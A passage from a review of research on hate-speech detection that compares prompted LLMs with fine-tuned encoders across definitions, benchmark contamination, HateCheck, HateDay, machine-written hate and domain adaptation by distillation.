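Adding the dataset's own definition, which should have helped most, beat the plain prompt in only four of nine cases, three of them with Flan-T5, and lowered macro-F1 by 1.1 points on average. The last column shows gains in six cases, but it reports the best of 16 prompts, chosen after the results were known. Someone with a new, unlabelled dataset wouldn't know which of the 16 to use.

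A definition's wording matters even when its content stays the same. Melis and colleagues note that the official definition of Measuring Hate Speech has the same elements as their base definition, yet Llama-3 scored 74.2 with the official definition and 70.7 with the base one.

*Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, found much the same on HateCheck with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. Adding HateCheck's own definition to a prompt without labelled examples raised the macro-F1 of the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, from 75.0 to 82.5. In the other 11 combinations of model and prompting method, the definition either made no significant difference or lowered the score by up to 3.6 points.

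Labelled examples similar to the test sentence helped far more than a definition did, raising macro-F1 by 8 to 14 points in prompts with no definition. But HateCheck's sentences come from templates, so the closest hateful example to "I hate women" was "I despise women". The gain would probably be smaller on real posts.

GPT-4o did well on German newspaper comments, but Weber and colleagues put the dataset's rules into every prompt, so their experiment can't show how much the rules helped this larger model.

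### The model keeps its own notion

A definition can fail because the model has already learned a concept of hate speech in training. Melis and colleagues' results on HateCheck show how that concept interferes with the definition. The table gives error rates for three kinds of sentence: non-hateful sentences that resemble hate or that abuse only an individual, indirect hate, and hate with altered spelling, such as "I h4te immigrants". Under the exception, attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech.

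| Prompt | Llama-3: harmless lookalikes | Llama-3: indirect hate | Mistral: harmless lookalikes | Mistral: indirect hate | Mistral: altered spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 47.6% | 1.7% | 34.8% | 18.8% | 20.8% |
| Definition with exception | 53.9% | 1.6% | 23.3% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Definition with implicit hate | 67.2% | 0.4% | 28.4% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Adding the exception led Mistral to raise fewer false alarms on the lookalikes, as intended, but Mistral also missed more hate with altered spelling, which the exception doesn't cover. It seems to have become less likely to flag anything, and a higher threshold would have the same effect. Llama-3 already flagged too much, and adding a definition made this worse. The exception lessened the problem, since Llama-3's best definition without the accessory elements had an error rate of 60.0% on the lookalikes, but the plain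 prompt still did better.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, measured this resistance more directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B decide whether to remove each of 500 Davidson tweets, first without a policy and then with either a permissive or a restrictive one. The permissive policy removes only posts that explicitly dehumanise people based on protected characteristics. The restrictive policy removes anything offensive, whatever the intent. They then counted how many of the tweets a model had originally removed it now allowed under the permissive policy, and how many it had originally allowed it now removed under the restrictive one.

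Llama changed 51% of these decisions under the permissive policy and 48% under the restrictive one. Mistral changed 73% and 58%.

These figures overstate the resistance. The permissive count includes tweets that Davidson's annotators had labelled as hate, which should stay removed under the study's own label table, so a model that keeps removing them is following the policy. On tweets labelled "offensive", which the permissive policy should allow, Llama reversed 67% of its removals and Mistral 82%. The restrictive count has the same flaw, because it includes tweets labelled neither hateful nor offensive, which should stay up. On offensive tweets the models had first allowed, Llama reversed 87.5% of its decisions and Mistral reversed all 13.

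Under the permissive policy, Llama thus kept removing about a third of the offensive tweets it had removed before, which is still a lot for a platform that relies on the prompt. This number is uncertain because the baseline prompt in the paper refers to a "health claim" for tweets as well as medical posts. If the team used that wording on tweets, the first round did not measure what the models classify as hate speech by default.

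### The labels depart from the written rule

A model can also follow a definition correctly and be marked wrong because the annotators did not. In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) tested whether classifiers reflect the definitions of the datasets they were trained on. They broke down the definitions of six datasets by which groups can be targets, whether these include dominant groups, how a post must refer to the group, and what it must incite. They then tagged HateCheck's sentences the same way and added attacks on men and white people, to work out which sentences a model trained on each dataset should flag.

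They fine-tuned two encoders, RoBERTa and fBERT, on each dataset. Because HateCheck's sentences are simple, they expected each model to reach at least 80% accuracy on whatever its dataset's definition covers. Most of the models fell short. Those trained on Measuring Hate Speech missed many attacks on the groups named in its definition, and those trained on HateXplain missed most of the hate. Only the models trained on Dynabench did well on most points, but they flagged attacks on white people, which Dynabench's definition excludes.

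HateCheck's sentences differ from the training posts, so covariate shift probably explains some of these failures. The labels are also inconsistent. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Khurana and colleagues found one post calling men trash labelled "hate" and two similar posts labelled "not hate". An LLM that applies any definition consistently will be marked wrong on at least one of the three.

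Khurana and colleagues also found that encoders fine-tuned on one dataset did not recognise more of another dataset's hateful posts when the two had similar definitions. They compared only recall on the hate class, but the result suggests that a dataset's published definition is a poor guide to how its annotators labelled posts.

### The rule is too vague to apply

Some definitions omit criteria that a classifier needs. According to Khurana and colleagues' breakdown, HateXplain's definition specifies only the target groups. It leaves open whether a slur, a stereotype or an insult is enough to count as hate speech, so a model prompted with this definition has to use its own criteria.

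Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, see the same problem in official policies, which rarely explain how to treat quotations, dialect or reclaimed slurs. Their method, LEDGER, leaves the policy and the classifying model unchanged and adds a list of more specific rules. A second LLM writes the rules after examining the classifier's errors on 240 to 480 labelled examples.

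A new rule can easily do harm, because one written to correct some posts may also apply to posts that the model already classified correctly. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \frac{\text{errors fixed} - \text{correct labels broken}}{\text{number of posts}}$$

LEDGER therefore has the model name the rule behind each decision. It then revises rules that cause new errors and deletes rules the model does not use. Within each section of the policy, the model checks exceptions before violations, and every rule states when it does not apply.

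On HateXplain and two other benchmarks, one of them about unfair contract terms, the added rules raised macro-F1 by 4.2 to 11.1 points over the policy alone. The original policies therefore left out something useful, but prompting with these rules is no longer zero-shot, because they come from the target dataset's labels. Some of the rules may clarify the policy, while others may only record the annotators' habits.

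### Models trained to apply a written policy

A few developers have trained LLMs to classify text under whatever policy the user supplies. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) compared 11 moderation systems and found only three that accept a policy this way. One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in two sizes and reasons about the policy before it answers. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a newer model that checks a text against each of several numbered policies separately.

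In the main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the model receives several policies at once, and a text counts as correct only if the model gets every policy right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from and 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. These numbers are low partly because the scoring is strict. With five policies and independent errors, for instance, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. The 14-point gain over the original model suggests that training can make a model considerably better at following policies.

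Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their own 9-billion-parameter model, CoPE, on examples whose labels conflict across policies, so that memorising a single policy would not work. In their tests across seven areas, including hate speech, it matched or beat much larger general models.

All these results come from the developers, and independent tests on hate speech still seem to be lacking. The "hate" scores in OpenAI's report measure whether the models write hateful content when people use them as chatbots, and the report gives no separate figures for classifying hate speech.

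OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reading and reasoning about a policy also takes more time and computation than running a classifier. In its own moderation, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find content that may be relevant, then applies an internal model of the same kind as gpt-oss-safeguard.

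## Whether the benchmarks measure generalisation

Most of the evidence for prompted LLMs comes from public datasets that are several years old. If the test posts were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorisation rather than the ability to classify new posts. Mistakes in an experiment can also produce high scores, and sentences researchers write for a test may be easier to classify than posts from a platform.

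### Test posts in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is more serious if the labels are included. A web corpus may contain a test tweet only because a news site quoted it, so the model was trained on the text but not the label. If the corpus contains a copy of the labelled dataset, the model could have memorised the labels. Encoders can also have been trained on test posts without labels. For example, BERTweet's pretraining tweets may include some from the benchmarks.

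Shubeli and colleagues measured the overlap between the test sets and OLMo's pretraining corpus, Dolma 1.7, which is public and has 3.4 billion documents. They searched the corpus for the full text of each test post. If that failed and the post had at least 13 words, they searched for every run of 13 consecutive words in it. They found matches for 55.6% of the Davidson test posts, 60.0% of HatEval's and 33.7% of HateXplain's.

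Labels are much harder to find. Only 0.2% to 0.7% of the test posts appear in OLMo's instruction and preference data, mostly in classification tasks that include the label. To see how much this could matter, suppose that a model recalls the correct label for a random share $m$ of the posts and ranks the remaining pairs with an AUC of $A$. It ranks a pair correctly whenever it recalls at least one of the two posts, so

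$$\text{AUC} = 1 - (1-m)^2(1-A)$$

With $m = 0.007$ and $A = 0.873$, recall adds less than 0.002. OLMo 7B's lead over the transferred BERT was about 0.20.

The search does not show whether Dolma contains labels next to the posts. In the worst case, Dolma has the label for every matching post and OLMo recalls them all. OLMo would then need an AUC of only 0.61 on the other Davidson posts to reach its score of 0.924, so recall could explain its lead there. On HateXplain it would still need 0.72 on the other posts, which is more than the transferred BERT's 0.67 and 0.69. On HatEval, recalling every matching label and guessing the rest would give 0.92, but OLMo scored 0.820, so it can't have recalled all those labels.

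Two other results also count against memorisation, but only weakly. The one-billion-parameter OLMo was pretrained on the same corpus and did worse than BERT, but small models usually memorise less. Accuracy was not consistently higher on the matching posts, but these differ from the rest in class balance and type of text. Shubeli and colleagues conclude that the overlap neither shows nor rules out memorisation.

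For this reason they added ToxiGen as a target, using the part that human annotators had rated. They set the matching rule before seeing any results and removed 60 of the 940 test statements, 32 because the full text was in Dolma and 28 because of a 13-word match. None of the remaining 880 appeared in OLMo's instruction or preference data. A looser search, which ignored case and punctuation and looked for texts that shared most of their eight-word sequences with the corpus, flagged none of them.

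OLMo 7B's AUC is 0.870 (95% interval 0.842 to 0.896), and even the lower bound is well above the best transferred BERT's 0.739. Verbatim copies of the test statements therefore can't explain OLMo's lead on ToxiGen. OLMo may still have seen paraphrases of them, and the test doesn't show how it would score on a cleaned version of Davidson. OLMo may also have learned from other labelled hate-speech posts in its instruction data, which would make it less of a zero-shot classifier even if it had never seen the test statements. LLaMA-3's training data are not public, so whether it saw the test statements is unknown for all four datasets.

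### Near-perfect scores on nine datasets

*LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports the highest cross-dataset scores in this literature. For each of nine datasets, it gives the best F1 achieved by a classifier trained on a different dataset, and these scores range from 0.95 to 1.00. The abstract concludes that LLMs offer "a huge advantage" over earlier methods. If the scores were sound, they would nearly settle whether such classifiers generalise.

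These results would not be evidence for prompting, however. Nasir and colleagues passed each post through LLaMA-7B or Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations, and took the 4,096 numbers from the last layer. They then trained a small classifier on these vectors, using 2,000 labelled posts from the source dataset. This is the method used with encoders, with a much larger model in place of BERT. They had first tried to extract a label from the text the models wrote, but reported very limited success.

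Some of the models had also been trained on posts from the target datasets. Nasir and colleagues used LLaMA and Vicuna both as released and after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled posts from each of the nine datasets, so no dataset was unseen for the fine-tuned versions. The table of best cross-dataset scores lists only "LLaMA" or "Vicuna", and the accompanying text doesn't make clear which entries are fine-tuned versions.

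This exposure can't explain all the scores. On a dataset of posts from Gab, the backbones as released had an in-domain F1 of 0.994, compared with 0.896 for the best earlier system. Nasir and colleagues tested on the entire dataset, including the 2,000 training posts, but those were only 6% of it. On one of the smaller datasets, training posts made up 67%.

Dropping the hardest posts made the task easier. The study kept only the "hateful" and "normal" tweets from Founta, leaving out "abusive" and "spam". For OLID and two related datasets, it selected harmless tweets using the labels for whether a tweet is offensive, and hateful tweets using the labels for whom an offensive tweet targets. But Wullach and colleagues also left out abusive tweets, and their BERT had a hate-class F1 of only 0.69 on Founta, even when trained on it. Nasir and colleagues report 0.998 on Founta for a classifier trained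 on Gab. They do not say how they averaged F1 over the two classes, which could matter on Founta, where 92% of the remaining tweets are harmless. It would make little difference on Gab, where the classes are nearly equal.

A more serious possibility is that the input contained the answer. Each fine-tuning example consisted of an instruction, the post and an output of either "HATEFUL" or "NEUTRAL". Nasir and colleagues write that they converted the posts to this format before extracting the vectors, but do not say whether they left the output blank. If they filled it in, the classifier could have recovered the label from the vector, and scores would be close to perfect whatever the source dataset.

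In a revised version from 2025, the team acknowledges that reviewers found the results too good to be true and worried about overlap between training and test data. The team suspects that some of the datasets were in the LLMs' pretraining data. It also tried to reproduce its own results within three months and failed because of incompatible software versions. The scores are not usable evidence for either kind of detector until someone reproduces them with a clean train-test split and a blank output field.

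### How HateCheck works

*HateCheck* avoids many of the problems of collected datasets because Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote its test sentences themselves. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. From this they derived 29 functional tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones that resemble them.

Two of the tests concern negation. One uses hateful sentences that negate something positive, and the other uses harmless sentences that negate something hateful. The table shows how often four detectors classified each kind correctly. SiftNinja was a commercial moderation system, and the two BERT models were fine-tuned on different datasets.

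| Example | Correct label | BERT, first model | BERT, second model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrant lives do not matter." | hateful | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| "No immigrant deserves to die." | not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective scores very well on the first test because it flags nearly every sentence, and SiftNinja scores very well on the second because it flags hardly any. Averaged over both tests, each is right about half the time, no better than guessing, so neither high score shows that the detector can handle negation. An ordinary test set would rarely contain enough such pairs to reveal this.

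The sentences have unusually clear labels. Röttger and colleagues left out humour, because whether a joke is hateful depends on contested values. Five annotators checked each sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of them. The team removed the rest, along with other sentences from the same templates. Using clear cases makes errors easy to interpret, but it also removes most of the disagreement between annotators that makes real posts hard to classify. The sentences average nine words and have no surrounding conversation.

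HateCheck and its labels have been public since 2020, so recent LLMs may have trained on both. The results of the search that Shubeli and colleagues used would be hard to interpret here, because a sentence as short as "I hate women" probably occurs on many web pages unrelated to the benchmark.

Researchers have since extended the method to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of these languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) added Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. LLMs drafted most of the translations and native speakers corrected them. Annotators checked 16,415 sentences, and the team kept 13,579 after excluding those that sounded unnatural, needed context or did not get the same label from all three annotators. Slang was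 still hardest for the models. The team also had an LLM write 19,802 less formal sentences, but annotators checked only 400 of these, so their labels are less certain.

### Prompting and fine-tuning in eight languages

Ghorbanpour and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector on collected and constructed texts. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders, XLM-T and mDeBERTa, on a dataset in each of eight languages. They prompted four LLMs with many prompts, some including up to five labelled examples from the dataset's training posts. The table gives the best macro-F1 of each method.

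| Language | Hateful share of dataset | Dataset: encoder | Dataset: zero-shot | Dataset: with examples | HateCheck: encoder | HateCheck: zero-shot | HateCheck: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.5% | **82.8** | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 86.4 | **86.5** |
| Portuguese | 31.5% | 73.2 | 73.4 | **73.7** | 58.9 | 83.4 | **86.6** |
| Hindi | 12.3% | **59.2** | 53.8 | 55.6 | 24.9 | 66.0 | **66.6** |
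| Arabic | 22.5% | 70.3 | **70.6** | 67.4 | 25.5 | 70.4 | **71.9** |
| French | 11.0% | 51.6 | **55.6** | 51.8 | 26.6 | 84.6 | **86.1** |
| Italian | 41.8% | **79.7** | 75.9 | 79.0 | 54.1 | 78.5 | **87.1** |
| German | 42.4% | **80.4** | 67.5 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | **89.7** |
| Turkish | – | **92.7** | 76.2 | 81.8 | – | – | – |

The encoders won on five of the eight datasets, while prompting won on HateCheck in all seven languages that it covers.

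The reversal on HateCheck does not establish that LLMs generalise better than encoders, because HateCheck differs from the other datasets in two ways. Its sentences are constructed, and the encoders were not trained on labelled examples from it, as they were for the other datasets. The missing training labels may explain the reversal more than the constructed sentences do. A fairer test would also train encoders on one Spanish dataset and test them on another.

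The threshold probably explains part of the encoders' failure on HateCheck. If about 69% of the sentences are hateful, as in the English version, a detector that flags nothing gets a macro-F1 of 24. The Hindi, Arabic and French encoders scored between 25 and 27, so they must have flagged very little. These are also the three languages with the smallest share of hate in the training data. A lower threshold might have raised their scores considerably, and AUC would show how well they ranked the sentences. But the threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LLMs were also ahead on HateCheck in the English experiments by Girón and colleagues, which did use AUC, with 0.82 against 0.66 for transferred encoders.

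The German results suggest that the choice of training texts matters too. People wrote the texts in the German dataset specifically to fool a detector, so they are not a natural sample of posts. The encoder trained on this adversarial dataset had the best HateCheck score of any encoder in the study.

Ghorbanpour and colleagues also varied the number of training posts in three languages where the encoders had outperformed prompting. Prompting was about as good as an XLM-T trained on 100 to 200 posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. With more training posts, the encoder was generally better on posts from the dataset it was trained on.

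### A random sample of tweets

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The labels were new, so the two LLMs in the study, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, can't have learned them in training.

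The score is average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Across all detectors, languages and countries, it averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing hate-speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real-world performance.

The fall in average precision from 87.2% on English HateCheck to 9.4% on the tweets reflects the workload a platform would face, but it does not measure lost generalisation, because the two datasets contain very different shares of hateful texts. Random scores give an average precision equal to that share, which is about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the tweets. The detectors' average on the tweets is 13 times this baseline, whereas even a perfect detector could reach only 1.45 times the baseline on HateCheck.

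Comparing detectors on the same texts avoids this problem. The results for English were:

| Detector | Existing datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 8B, prompted | 36.1 | 87.4 | 3.5 |
| Best open-source hate-speech model | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| Perspective | **58.9** | **95.1** | **10.1** |

Llama beat the best open-source hate-speech model on HateCheck but had only about half that model's average precision on the random tweets. A team that used HateCheck to choose between them would have picked the model that ranks ordinary tweets worse. The result is somewhat uncertain because only about 140 of the 20,000 tweets (0.7%) were hateful. Average precision also favours finely graded scores, so extracting the LLMs' scores differently might have narrowed the gap. Both LLMs are small and date from 2024.

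Perspective did best in most languages, but local training data gave the largest advantage in Nigeria, where an open-source model scored 30.9 on the random tweets, compared with 8.6 for Perspective and 2.6 for Llama.

Offensive tweets were a major source of false alarms. They were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and made up about a third of the best detector's 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Some of the harmless tweets with high scores quoted hate speech to question it, which is one of the cases HateCheck tests.

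Different definitions of hate speech explain some of the other errors. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech, and these attacks make up 66% of the hate in its German sample. HateCheck labels "Death to all capitalists" as not hateful. No detector can satisfy both benchmarks without being told which rule applies, so a low score on HateDay partly reflects concept shift.

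### Hate speech written by language models

The cleanest test for contamination used ToxiGen's machine-written statements, so it matters whether results on such text carry over to human posts. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six LLMs write about 34 identity groups, often with prompts designed to bypass the models' safeguards. After removing refusals, they labelled 7,838 samples by hand and tested eight detectors, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and several encoders.

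All eight detectors did better on the machine-written text than on human posts from Measuring Hate Speech. The best detector, an encoder called TweetHate, had a macro-F1 of 0.864 on the machine-written text and 0.742 on the human posts. For an encoder trained on HateXplain, the scores were 0.755 and 0.558. A good result on machine-written text may therefore overstate how well a detector handles real posts, though different people annotated the two sets.

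Scores also depended on which model had written the text. Perspective's score fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5 samples to 0.621 on GPT-4 samples. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to profanity, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless samples but only 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective's accuracy on harmless samples fell from 0.815 to 0.463, which suggests that much of the overall drop came from flagging profane but harmless text as hateful.

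Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. On the original samples, TweetHate was again the best of the detectors, with an F1 of 0.844, and the detectors again did worse on human posts. They also prompted GPT-5-mini to label the original samples. They report an F1 of 0.865 for GPT-5-mini next to TweetHate's original 0.864, but the first figure is for the hate class alone and the second is a macro-F1. TweetHate's precision and recall give a hate-class F1 of 0.848, so GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead on that measure. Both had an accuracy of 0.866.

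GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the hateful samples and TweetHate 81%, but TweetHate had higher precision (0.89 against 0.82). GPT-5-mini labelled 748 harmless samples as hateful and only 270 hateful ones as harmless, so even this newer model tended to over-flag.

Becker and colleagues then generated new samples and used GPT-5-mini's labels as the correct answers, so a detector's score on this set measures its agreement with GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's newer moderation model came first, which they suggest is because the same company made both models. In a manual check of 900 samples, GPT-5-mini's labels matched human labels 87.6% of the time. The new samples also contain no hate speech from GPT-4, GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-20b, because the models' safeguards blocked every attempt to generate it. Nearly all the hateful samples come from older or smaller models, so the set can't be used to measure how well detectors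 recognise hate speech written by the strongest current ones.

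## Adapting a detector to a new dataset

A platform whose detector does badly on its own posts can change the training data, the model or both. Its options depend on whether it has no posts from the new setting, only unlabelled ones, or a few hundred that people have labelled. In recent studies the largest gains came from using an LLM, though the LLM did not always do the final classification.

### With no data from the target

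An encoder trained on several datasets should be less likely to rely on a cue that works in only one of them. Antypas and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned four encoders on 58,213 tweets pooled from 13 datasets. Their average macro-F1 over 12 test sets ranged from 67.9 to 70.7, compared with 57.2 to 61.0 when trained on the best single dataset. These figures overstate the benefit of pooling for an unseen dataset, because the pool contained training tweets from every test dataset.

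The pool was also much larger than any single dataset. To control for size, they drew a sample from the pool that was the same size as the best single dataset, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets. BERTweet still gained about 10 points from the variety, but TimeLMs and RoBERTa gained only about 3, all of it from the pandemic tweets. Without that test set, training on the pooled sample or the single dataset gives these two models average scores within half a point of each other.

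Shubeli and colleagues ran a cleaner test by leaving the target dataset out of the pool. On each of the three targets, detectors trained on the pool scored 0.027 to 0.041 higher in AUC than those trained on the better of the two single sources. Cutting the pool to the size of the largest single source lowered the mean AUC only from 0.731 to 0.725, so most of the gain came from the variety of the training data rather than the amount.

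The PEACE encoder of Sheth and colleagues adds sentiment and aggression cues, which should hold on any platform. Two RoBERTa models, one already trained to recognise sentiment and the other aggression, weight each word in a post by its importance to their task. A small network merges the two sets of weights into one weight per word, and the hate detector scales its word vectors by these merged weights. PEACE transferred better than the other encoders in that study, though still poorly.

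Replacing the encoder with an LLM and fine-tuning it on the same source dataset helps much more. Girón and colleagues attached a classification layer to the vector of the last token in the post, so the model outputs a score directly and needs no prompt. For the larger models they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. LLMs trained this way on Measuring Hate Speech had mean AUCs of 0.85 to 0.91 on other datasets, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for encoders.

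The advantage is much smaller in-domain. Mistral 7B leads BERT by 0.04 on held-out posts from Measuring Hate Speech, compared with 0.15 on the other datasets. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su et al., 2026) reports only in-domain tests and found almost no difference between models. On a merged set of about 54,680 posts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a macro-F1 of 0.863 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.856 for RoBERTa and 0.857 for DeBERTa. A team that tested only on held-out posts from the source dataset could easily conclude that the larger model was not worth its cost.

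A fine-tuned model can also do well on held-out posts from its training dataset but fail on other datasets. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral fine-tuned on HateXplain had an AUC of 0.924 on held-out HateXplain posts, about as good as any model in the study, but 0.524 on HateCheck and 0.670 on Stormfront. The other seven LLMs trained on HateXplain averaged between 0.788 and 0.884 on other datasets. Each figure comes from one run, so Mistral's may have been an unlucky one, but the failure was visible only in tests on other datasets.

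A linear probe is a variant that takes less compute to train. It leaves the large model unchanged and trains only the classification layer. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that a probe on NV-Embed, a large text embedding model, did better across datasets than a fully fine-tuned smaller model, but the smaller model could process more posts per second.

### Training one LLM on many datasets

Edman and colleagues combined pooling with LLM fine-tuning. They rewrote 36 English datasets, about 650,000 examples, as questions and answers, and fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on them. Each dataset keeps its own labels, which avoids binarisation. Yes-or-no labels become a question about whether a text belongs in a category such as "hateful", several classes become a multiple-choice question, and layered labels become a short conversation in which a "yes" leads to a further question. The model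 did much better when it answered with a letter than when it wrote out the category's name.

To test transfer, nine more models were trained, each without one of the nine benchmark datasets. The table separates the main yes-or-no question of five datasets from the other 12 tasks. Most scores are macro-F1.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Main yes-or-no questions (5) | Other tasks (12) | All tasks (17) |
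|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 67.4 | 43.3 | 50.4 |
| All datasets except the target | 73.2 | 49.4 | 56.4 |
| All datasets | 78.2 | 67.0 | 70.3 |

On the main questions, training on other teams' datasets gave about half of the improvement and brought the small model close to GPT-5-mini, which averaged 74.6 on them without fine-tuning. On the other tasks, such as sorting sexist posts into types, three-quarters of the improvement came from the target dataset's training data. A model can learn a good deal from other datasets about what counts as hateful or offensive, but little about the categories one team invented.

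The gain on the main questions may be somewhat too high. The largest gain, from 59.8 to 78.4, is on AMI18, a dataset from a 2018 challenge on detecting misogyny. When Edman and colleagues left out AMI18, they kept HatEval in the training data. HatEval's training tweets about women came from two such challenges, so the two datasets may share tweets or at least a collection method.

On six of the 17 tasks, the model scored below zero-shot after training without the target dataset. Three of the six involve deciding whether an offensive post targets someone, or whether a hateful post targets an individual. Edman and colleagues suspect that differences in guidelines or data collection are the cause, since the targeted share is 51% in HatEval's training data but 85% and 88% in the other two datasets. A model that learns from those two that nearly every such post is targeted will do badly on HatEval.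 On two of these three tasks, the model stayed below its zero-shot score even after training on the target's own data.

With this method, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 71.7 over all tasks, slightly more than the 4-billion one, but the 0.6-billion model averaged 29.4, partly because it often failed to give an answer in the required form. Training on English alone made the fully trained model worse than the original Qwen3 at classifying posts in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset avoided most of this decline.

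### With unlabelled posts from the target

Most platforms have plenty of their own posts without labels. Before LLMs, researchers used such posts mainly to make an encoder familiar with the target's language. In continued pretraining, BERT predicts hidden words in the target posts and is then fine-tuned on the labelled source dataset. UDALM, a related method, keeps both tasks going at once by minimising

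$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{source labels}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{hidden words in target}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1/9 in the experiments of Shubeli and colleagues. *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (2022) compares several other methods of this kind. One has BERT predict "pivots", words that are frequent in both datasets and predict the source labels. Another trains the encoder against an opponent so that source and target posts get similar vectors.

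At least one of these tests used target labels. *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection* (2022) chose the settings for its own method and all the baselines by their macro-F1 on a small labelled sample from the target, which a platform with no labels could not do. Shubeli and colleagues chose their settings without target labels.

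In self-training, the encoder labels the target posts itself, and these labels, called pseudo-labels, then serve as training data. Shubeli and colleagues tested a version in which the source-trained BERT scores every target post and keeps those where it gives either class a probability of at least 0.85. They then fine-tune BERT on these posts with its own labels, rescore the pool and repeat the process for up to six rounds.

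Training BERT on its own confident labels for target posts lowered mean AUC from 0.672 to 0.647, probably because BERT is most confident where a shortcut applies. If it has learned from the source dataset that "border" signals hate, it will confidently label target posts containing that word as hateful, and training on those labels strengthens the shortcut. BERT trained on HatEval was not confident about any target post, so results on the two transfers from HatEval did not change.

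The successful method, called distillation, uses LLaMA-3 as a teacher for BERT:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the source dataset.
2. Prompt LLaMA-3 with the ten questions for each unlabelled target post, and average the results into a score $q$ between 0 and 1.
3. Keep a post only if $\max(q, 1-q) \geq 0.85$. Label it "hate" if $q$ is at least 0.85 and "not hate" if $q$ is at most 0.15.
4. Fine-tune the source-trained BERT once on these posts and pseudo-labels.

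The table compares the methods by mean AUC over the six transfers. Tri-training trains each of three BERT models on the posts that the other two label the same way. Agreement self-training uses BERT's labels, but only for posts where BERT's score is close to LLaMA-3's.

| Method | Role of LLaMA-3 | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no adaptation | none | 0.672 |
| Self-training | none | 0.647 |
| Tri-training | none | 0.703 |
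| Continued pretraining | none | 0.711 |
| UDALM | none | 0.715 |
| Pooling the two other datasets | none | 0.731 |
| Agreement self-training | selects posts | 0.778 |
| Distillation | selects and labels posts | 0.861 |
| LLaMA-3, prompted | classifies the test posts | **0.874** |

Pooling, which uses no target posts, beat every method that used target posts without an LLM. Familiarity with the target's language therefore seems to matter less than better evidence about which posts are hateful. The result for agreement self-training fits this, since the posts BERT and LLaMA-3 already agree on are mostly ones BERT can classify, so training on them adds little.

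Distillation from LLaMA-3 made BERT nearly as accurate as LLaMA-3 itself. On Davidson, BERT did better than LLaMA-3, with AUCs of 0.966 and 0.967 against 0.945. LLaMA-3 made few confident errors there, and a small encoder can easily learn the crude language that makes up most of the hate class. On HatEval and HateXplain, where more of the labels were wrong, BERT's AUC was about 0.03 lower than LLaMA-3's.

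The method's success depends on the teacher model. Distillation from OLMo 7B worked as well as from LLaMA-3, with a mean AUC of 0.875. But on ToxiGen, the one-billion-parameter OLMo ranked harmless statements above harmful ones, and 61% of the unlabelled statements still passed the confidence filter. BERT learned the reversed ranking, and its mean AUC fell from 0.632 to 0.371. The filter can't detect a reversed ranking because it measures only confidence. Shubeli and colleagues point out that a small labelled sample could have revealed the problem in advance.

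The posts that the LLM labels don't have to come from the target dataset. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had LLMs label texts collected from web forums and similar pages. Adding about 46,000 texts labelled by Qwen2.5-14B to the human-labelled training data raised BERT's overall macro-F1 on 16 test sets from 71.6 to 75.2. Most of this gain came from Davidson (with offensive tweets counted as hate), where BERT's score rose from 49.4 to 78.4. Its scores on the other six English test sets rose or fell by less than four points, and its German average fell.

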